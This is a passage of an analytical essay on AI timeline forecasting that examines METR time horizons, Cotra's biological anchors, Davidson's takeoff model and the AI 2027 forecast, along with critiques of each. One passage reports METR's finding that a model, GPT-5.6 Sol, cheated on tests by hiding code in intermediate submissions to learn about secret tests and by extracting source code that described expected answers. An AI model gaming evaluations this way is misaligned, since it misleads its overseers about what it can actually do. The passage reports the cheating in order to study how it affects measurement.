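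Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest why he finds this. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because success on long tasks improved more than the formula would predict from success on shorter ones.

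Those estimates in minutes are unreliable because they rest on only four percentages, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, someone who looks at 50% success would conclude that AI is improving at real research about as fast as METR's charts suggest, while someone who looks at 80% would see almost no progress, even if both were looking at the same agents. They should agree on a success rate before arguing about whether the trend applies to real work, and the right rate depends on whether a person will check the output.

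### Where the tasks run out

METR's task suite is now close to saturated, although its scale was supposed to solve that problem. In January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, which is why METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

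The estimated task times are rough. METR's analysis in March suggests that the time one person takes is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. The longest entries in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, so the best models' horizons are probably too high. METR's tentative correction would lower them by about 30%, though reductions anywhere from 0% to 60% remain plausible. A 30% reduction is half a doubling, or about two months of progress on the trend.

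The shape of the curve can matter just as much. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula allows for very few failures on easy tasks, so a few real ones flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026, depended on how METR counted cheating. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets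 a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, so the choice of scoring rule matters as much as about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded from its wider evaluation that Sol was not far ahead of other models, which shows how much it had come to rely on evidence other than the horizon. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their bearing on AI research. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

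On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

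These results fit the way companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system practises on problems and receives a reward when it solves one. This works best when a computer can easily check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling without much improvement in the judgment that research also needs.

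### When to trust a new slope

Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether to use the seven-month doubling time or a shorter one. METR's first report, in March 2025, mentioned that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the later update, points out that only six data points supported this. A forecaster who looks for a change in the growth rate after seeing the data can usually find one, so it made sense then to stay close to the longer trend.

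Later models allow a fairer test of the idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Nine months later, the best model should have had a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes if horizons double every seven months or so, or about 4 hours 45 minutes if they double every four. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and the lower end of its interval was 2 hours 50 minutes, just above the slower prediction. The test isn't conclusive, because the starting point is uncertain too. But it avoids the range below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that progress was unusually easy and which probably exaggerates the 89-day figure.

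The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one score, is a useful cross-check. Epoch uses models that have taken two of the tests to estimate how much harder one is than the other, so it can compare models that never took the same test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon's doubling time fell from seven or eight months to four, which is close to the change in METR's data.

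The two measures agree partly because the rule of thumb comes from the models that METR tested. Both also favour work that a computer can mark, which is what AI companies train for. But the index shows the speed-up without using METR's human completion times. Both kinds of evidence were available by the end of 2025, so a forecaster then had good reason to put more than half the weight on the faster slope.

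Ajeya Cotra put less weight on it when she made her predictions on 14 January 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with the doubling times that METR published two weeks later would have given about 22, 45 and 120 hours. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.6 in February and, after correcting its curve-fitting in early March, put it at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

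This was a reasonable update, but the 12-hour figure was a poor measurement. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) argued that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. It quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At 80% success, Opus 4.6 was on the existing trend or slightly below it. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025.

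Benjamin Todd asked the same question about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that it was a single data point. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in computing power that the company couldn't repeat. He also named in advance some results that would change his mind, including Mythos reaching an 80% horizon of six hours, as its scores on Anthropic's own index suggested it would. METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, shows a horizon of about four hours. This is less than Todd calculated the acceleration would require, but about four times the figure for Opus 4.6, so it didn't settle the question.

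Whether a slope will last depends on what causes it. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 mostly to reinforcement learning, which was easy to expand at first because it used little computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing budget, it can't grow faster than the budget, so the essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years at the faster rate would have left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. The essay also said that AI might speed up its own development and make growth superexponential. According to Mother Jones, METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that development was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which makes the predicted slowdown look less likely for that company.

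### Choosing the level

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give a date for transformative AI unless we knew what horizon transformative AI requires. METR wrote in its original paper that if the trend applied to real software work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Many readers took this as a forecast of AGI within five years, reasoning that few jobs involve tasks longer than a month. METR rejects such inferences. Its horizons describe what a newcomer could do in the given time, on tasks that are mostly in software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

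Forecasters who do choose a level have to defend it with arguments that don't rest on the trend. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies double the speed of their research, and that broadly human-level AI would follow soon after. The chart provides no evidence for this claim about how research works. Epoch's index has the same limitation. Its units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 or 200 has no meaning apart from the models that reach it.

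If the horizon keeps doubling, the forecast date for AGI depends little on the exact horizon AGI is assumed to require. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, or 480 times as long as a month. That is nine doublings, which take 3.2 years at 131 days each and 4.8 years at 196. Two people who accept the trend should therefore be at most about five years apart, even if one thinks AGI requires month-long tasks and the other thinks it requires career-long ones. A much larger disagreement must come from something else, such as whether the trend will continue or whether any horizon on this kind of task would be enough.

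One of Todd's readers doubted that it would be. A junior programmer who can complete tasks that take several weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. The senior programmer has learned to decide what is worth building and to notice when a plan has gone wrong, and a longer self-contained assignment may not test either skill.

AI could also improve more slowly at other kinds of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for managing people is a thousand times shorter than the horizon for coding, which puts it about ten doublings behind. If it also doubles every 131 days, it will reach today's coding level in about 3.6 years. If it doubles every two years, it will take twenty years. Second Thoughts compares this to manufacturing, where wind turbines have become cheaper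 much more slowly than transistors. A forecaster who expects software engineering and management to transform the economy together also needs a measured trend for management, which METR's suite cannot provide.

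## Models that compare computing power with a requirement

Forecasters who extend a trend still need to know the level at which AI becomes transformative. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated from brains, human lifetimes and evolution how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much. She called the report a work in progress, but it became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that he found it the "most informative" forecast available.

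### From brains to a date

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, one of the most advanced AI models of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra considered six possible computing requirements for transformative AI, which she called anchors, and used her judgment to decide how much weight to give each.

| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
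|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from attempts lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with attempts lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with attempts lasting months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
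| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems did on the way to humans | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 32 years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so the anchor is about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only ten times what GPT-3 used. She gave this anchor little weight, partly because somebody could probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation, and partly because AI systems need far more examples than children do. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

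In the neural-network anchors, the horizon (not the same as METR's time horizon) is how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to this horizon, so learning from day-long attempts takes 86,400 times as much as learning from one-second attempts, a difference of nearly five orders of magnitude.

Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the amount developers can afford. For each anchor, Cotra calculated when the two would meet, and she then combined the results. Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 (which Cotra usually rounded to 2050) and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are the chances that someone could afford enough computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra used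 that as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI because she considered computation the key bottleneck.

Suppose developers can afford 10²⁵ FLOP and need 10³⁵, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If the compute they can afford grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (about 2.5-fold), they close the gap in 25 years. At 0.8 orders a year, they close it in 12.5 years. An error of two orders in the requirement would move the date by five years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. The date depends on both the gap and the growth rate, and the growth rate is easier to check.

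In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040. Convergence Analysis, a research group, lists her other revised probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She said the changes came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events in the world.

### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), whose subtitle calls it "the trick that never works". He wrote it as a dialogue with imaginary versions of the forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain does 10¹³ operations a second. By extrapolating the speed of supercomputers, he predicted that they would reach that figure by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level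 AI did not arrive.

Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of the available computing power. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thought we know "almost nothing" about how it changes the requirement. He compared this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

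Yudkowsky also denied that brains indicate how much computing power a machine would need. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel. A chip can do billions of operations one after another, which solves some problems with much less computation. Brains also compute about half a million times less energy-efficiently than the physical limit at their temperature. He saw no reason to expect the brain's software, which is much younger than neurons, to be near its limit.

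He objected to Cotra's report in particular because he thought AI advances through new methods that nobody can extrapolate. He estimated that her rate of progress implied researchers could reproduce any AI result of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power, which he found absurd. He expected the next new method to reduce the computing power AGI requires, so that AGI would arrive earlier than Cotra's dates. He also cited Platt's law, the joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did.

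Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's argument neither assumed modern deep learning nor ruled out new methods. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but thought the method still useful for setting limits. If training on the scale of evolution would be enough, then AGI should arrive by roughly the date when someone can afford that training, and better ideas can only make it arrive sooner. This is a reasonable use of the evolution anchor, but it doesn't justify a median, because a forecaster with only a latest date must still judge how much earlier AGI is likely to arrive.

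Other replies concerned new methods. Alexander's 2022 review quotes Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, who argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with, so tracking computing power also captures some of the progress in ideas. Charlie Steiner replied that this could be true even if better software could, at a time nobody can predict, reduce the hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

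Paul Christiano used data from chess to compare progress in hardware and software. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the same computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered more by the 1995 standard. But software mattered more by the standard of 2015, which the old program could not have reached on any realistic amount of hardware. The measured value of better algorithms thus depends on whether the target is an old achievement or a new one, and this dependence later turned out to be the weak point in Cotra's estimate.

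Platt's law was Yudkowsky's weakest argument. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and it matched the law poorly until he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years away. Even a perfect match would have been a reason to suspect Cotra's number but would not have been evidence about any of her inputs.

### When AI does part of the research

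Cotra's calculation left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Tom Davidson, who had earlier estimated when AGI would arrive without looking at current systems, added this possibility in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he took the training requirement from the biological anchors method, then divided software and hardware research into many tasks that AI would gradually take over.

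The important new input is the gap in effective computation between an AI that could do 20% of tasks and one that could do all of them. Effective computation counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so an algorithm that halves the FLOP needed for a given result doubles effective computation. Davidson estimated the gap from seven considerations, including how animals' abilities change with brain size. His central estimates were two orders of magnitude to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and four more to reach 100%.

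In Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development in two ways. Once AI can do a useful share of work, investors spend more on chips and training. AI also adds to the research effort that improves the algorithms and chips behind the next system. The model assumes that doubling the inputs to software research yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If AI did all of the research and nothing else held it back, one doubling of efficiency would double the research effort, which would produce another 1.25 doublings, then about 1.56, and so on. With a figure below 1, each round would be smaller than the last and the acceleration would fade.

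According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson concluded that AI would go from doing 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years and become significantly superhuman less than a year later. The feedback brought AGI only about ten years closer, from 2053 to 2043 in Alexander's later account. It had little effect in the early years, when AI did hardly any of the research, so the date still depended mostly on the inputs Davidson shared with Cotra. Kannegieter, who reviewed the model and discussed the review with Davidson, gave five arguments for moving the dates later. But the inputs turned out to be wrong, and correcting them would move the dates earlier.

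### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025, researchers had five years of data on growth that Cotra had to predict. Crox (2025) compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update*. Effective computation was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applied the same comparison to Cotra's forecast and mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had estimated about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, which means that each year algorithms needed only a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result. Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson had come close on budgets and chip prices but had ignored that developers were also training models for longer.

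Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment.

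The table uses an illustrative gap of ten orders of magnitude to show roughly how much this input mattered. It holds growth in physical computation constant and changes only the algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total growth, orders per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, Cotra's estimate | 0.40 | 25 |
| 68%, the AlexNet data without her adjustment | 0.51 | 19½ |
| 200%, the later measurement | 0.76 | 13 |

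In this simplified case, this one input accounts for a delay of twelve years. Between five and six of those years come from Cotra's adjustment, and the rest come from using AlexNet as the yardstick. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets, and by 2019 AlexNet was an easy target. Christiano's chess comparison had pointed to the same problem. Yet Alexander's 2022 review described the model as not very sensitive to algorithmic progress.

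Davidson's error came less from a single source. The growth rates that Crox lists for Davidson's model imply that physical computation would roughly double each year, but developers had been increasing it four- or five-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, this difference explains about half of the shortfall in growth, and faster algorithms explain the other half.

Crox also reran the model to see how far each correction moved the date at which AI could do all economically valuable tasks.

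| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The two corrections overlap, because faster growth saves less time when the gap is smaller. The growth correction accounts for a little over five of the roughly eleven years if applied first, and three or four if applied second. Crox then allowed for investment slowing as data centres approach a trillion dollars and settled on about 2030.

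But only the corrections to the growth rates came from measurement. Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP by assuming that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then applying Davidson's own estimate of the remaining gap. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. So more than half of the correction may rest on the quantity that Yudkowsky said we know almost nothing about.

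The measured growth rates have problems too. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years. This method understates progress if the developers with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, and overstates it if developers with less computing power have better ones.

### Was it one bad number?

Alexander considers the report nearly right. AI did improve mainly through more computation, as Cotra assumed, and he thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. His view of the remaining distance is an impression, because nobody will know how much computing power transformative AI requires until someone builds it. The evidence since 2020 therefore shows how fast developers are moving, but not how much more computing power they need.

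*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was at fault. Its author accepts that people can often combine rough guesses successfully. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this only works when the guesser roughly understands every step. The author, who had never bought a car, tried to estimate the number of car dealerships in America from how often people buy cars and how long a sale takes, and got a tenth of the true figure of 60,000. An estimate of the computation that AGI needs can be wrong by far more than that, and careful estimates of chip prices will not correct the error.

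The post's main example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had no obvious role in producing human intelligence. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon network would barely change the result. But if the other anchors hardly affect the median, six comparisons support it little more than one would, and the date's plausibility depends mostly on that of the medium-horizon comparison. David Roodman had already made the report's "ecumenical" approach his main criticism when he reviewed a draft in April 2020 (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*).

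Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has arrived. Models that reason at length before answering gain ability from computation during use, which Cotra's training requirement doesn't count. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. One reader replied that the added computation during use gave roughly two years of progress but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates would come to look too late, but better algorithms and growth in hardware explain much of that without a new method.

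Another explanation is that Cotra would have reached a respectable date whatever data she had. A reader of Alexander's 2026 review suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable. Alexander doubted this because she had so few studies to choose from. The reader replied that she had plenty of room to adjust, since her 2022 revision brought the date forward through about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. This proves nothing about her motives, but the model could produce very different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, replacing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't just admit that the intuition came first.

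Cotra and Kokotajlo both used judgment to reach their dates, but readers could see from the spreadsheet which judgments made the dates differ. Five years later, reviewers could also compare her growth rates with data and trace much of the error to a paragraph she had marked as weak. If she had published just "2050", they could have said only that it looked late.

They are still comparing the date with opinion, because it hasn't arrived yet. Alexander says a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and in *My AI Opinions* his own median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. But he gives a 25% chance that it will take until after 2045, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gave a date close to Cotra's original one. Cotra, now at METR, has moved a long way from that view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November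 2026 she thought Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Being able to correct a model in five years doesn't help people who have to act before then. Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion, and Alexander expected the report to affect millions of dollars of its funding. Anyone who planned around 2050 was relying on an input that the report's author had barely researched. The critic thinks the report probably made its readers' policies worse, but doesn't identify a decision that would have gone differently. The published forecast did include a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031.

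One reader of the critic's post described a different way to publish such an estimate. In 2015 the reader's employer wanted a figure for the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, but reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The reader said so in the introduction and gave the client a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. Cotra's range was narrower, and people wanted a date. In 2020 she could have calculated the results for 30%, 68% and 200% algorithmic progress and published them beside the date.

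## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet, later became head of the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* with several supporting forecasts and their code. One of these, the *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The rest of the scenario depends on this date because the group expected such a system to speed up AI research substantially.

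Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, calculated the date in two ways. In the first, they extended the trend in METR's time horizons. In the second, they started from a benchmark and estimated how long AI would need to learn what it doesn't test.

### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and doubles it repeatedly until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters then add a few months for the system to become cheap enough, and shorten the total time because AI would already be helping with research. A program repeats the calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose, to produce a spread of dates.

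In June 2025, the computational physicist titotal reviewed the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The table lists the main inputs and the basis for each.

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's data, without the error bars |
| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, informed by METR's data |
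| Shape of the curve | Steady or accelerating, about 40% each | Judgment |
| Shortening of each doubling, if accelerating | 10%, with no range | Judgment |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgment |
| Delay until it is cheap enough | A few months | Judgment |
| Help from AI before then | Grows along the way | Judgment |

Only the starting horizon is a direct measurement. METR had reported doubling times of seven months for 2019–2025 and three and a half months for 2024–2025, and the forecasters chose a value between the two. The critic titotal thought they should have estimated the long-run rate, because METR had warned that the recent speed-up might be a one-time boost.

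The two forecasters chose very different requirements because METR's tasks are tidier than real engineering. Lifland allowed for this by requiring ten years, 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* jokes about the group's reputation for extending straight lines on graphs, and says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". But the forecasters gave equal weight to a line that bends upwards, which had a large effect on the result.

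### What the 10% rule implies

In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1, the one after that 3.6, and so on. Adding up all of them, without end, gives a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

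(T₀/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

This never exceeds T₀/α, however large n gets. The starting horizon and the horizon a superhuman coder needs affect only n, so neither can push the date past that limit. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each forecaster's required horizon, starting from a 15-minute horizon and before adjusting for cost or help from AI. It counts a month as 167 working hours.

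| Required horizon | Doublings needed | All take 4.5 months | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 36 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 51 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 90 months | 45 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changes the forecast by more than two years with steady doublings and by about eight months with the 10% rule. The rule makes the forecast look robust, since two people with very different standards get similar dates, but the dates are similar because of the formula, not because of anything either of them knows about coding.

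A Reddit user lowered the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which describes a machine that can't do anything. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. Starting that low requires about 36 extra doublings. They would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each, but under the 10% rule they delay Jurkovic's date by only 15 months.

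The formula stops making sense after 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. titotal didn't think this alone disqualified the curve, because a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and useless afterwards, and the model switches to a different forecast once AI reaches the required horizon. But a curve with such odd properties needs good evidence, and so does the choice of 10%. Changing it to 5% moves the limit from 45 months to 90. The April version drew the length of the first doubling from a range but used 10% in every run, so its spread of dates left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

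### The case for an accelerating curve

AI 2027 gave several reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter. The most intuitive is that long tasks don't differ much from very long ones. The report's guess was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because a year-long project requires few skills that a week-long one doesn't. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess matches the 10% rule. titotal doubted the guess. An amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project takes someone with years of experience, and language models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

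They also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, citing GPT-4, which reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3, which came out after one month. titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration. If two models came out 24 months apart, but the earlier one had waited seven months and the later one only one, the company had finished them 30 months apart, so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest.

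AI 2027 also cited METR's 3.5-month doublings, but these are equally consistent with a shift to a new steady rate, a temporary boost, or continuing acceleration.

A more abstract argument for accelerating growth is that an AI able to do everything skilled people can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. A steadily doubling horizon never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable basis for giving accelerating growth some probability, but it doesn't show whether the bend comes in 2025 or at a horizon of fifty years, and it doesn't support 10% over 3%.

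Past data can't settle this either. Run backwards six years from early 2025, the 10% curve contains about nine doublings, while steady seven-month doubling gives just over ten. The two curves differ by a factor of a little over two in 2019, when horizons were a second or two long and hard to measure. Yet the 10% curve reaches infinity around the end of 2028, and the steady curve never does. titotal stressed that "superexponential" describes infinitely many curves, so evidence of some speed-up doesn't support the 10% curve in particular.

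### A benchmark plus the remaining gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* presents as the more complex. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems on which METR compared AI agents with human experts. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and extended it to estimate when AI would saturate the benchmark. They then listed abilities that an AI with top scores might still lack, such as completing longer projects, working in large existing codebases, and working without quick feedback. They estimated how long each gap would take to close, added time for gaps they hadn't thought of, and again shortened the total to account for AI's help with research.

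The model uses measured RE-Bench scores, but it relies on judgment for the highest possible score, the list of gaps and the time needed to close each one. Closing those gaps accounts for most of the time the model forecasts.

*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. It also includes a reply that, in the past, it was clearer that AI could beat a given benchmark and still be nowhere near superhuman coding, with the concession that chess is a warning because people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master it. Allowing for unknown gaps helps, but nobody can say how large the allowance should be.

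Forecasters using the same model got quite different dates. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch, a forecasting firm. Two of the three ranges ran past 2050. Each then made an "all-things-considered" forecast, and the medians moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch added a year to its median because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or might not make superhuman coding their top priority.

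None of those final medians is 2027, the year in the scenario's title. In a discussion under *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one author explained that the scenario was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes (their single most likely dates). Someone replied that the group had found its "mode" by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which gives dates that are too early. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 40% chance of taking one year, 30% of taking two and 30% of taking three. Each stage is most likely to take one year, so a scenario that assumes the most likely length each time ends after two years. But the chance of finishing in two years is only 16%, and the most likely total is four years, at 33%.

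### What the authors conceded

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it was published, agreed with parts of it, and promised several changes to the write-up. The authors then published a reply and paid titotal a bounty for the corrections. They dropped the argument about release delays. They admitted that a graph they had shared on social media didn't closely represent the runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, and promised to be more careful. They also accepted titotal's analysis showing that their dates for saturating RE-Bench were inconsistent with their own time-horizon trend, and said it was plausible that RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model.

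But they defended the guess about RE-Bench's maximum score, arguing that a curve with a guessed ceiling was better than no curve. They also kept the possibility of accelerating growth.

titotal had complained as well that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. Such mismatches are more serious than a debatable input, because a reader who disagrees with a stated assumption can change it, while a reader misled about the calculation will change the wrong thing. Another critic found further speed-ups tucked into the benchmark method, such as a shorter doubling time once AI has saturated RE-Bench. An author answered that this hardly affected the dates, since extending the time horizon accounted for little of the total wait in that method.

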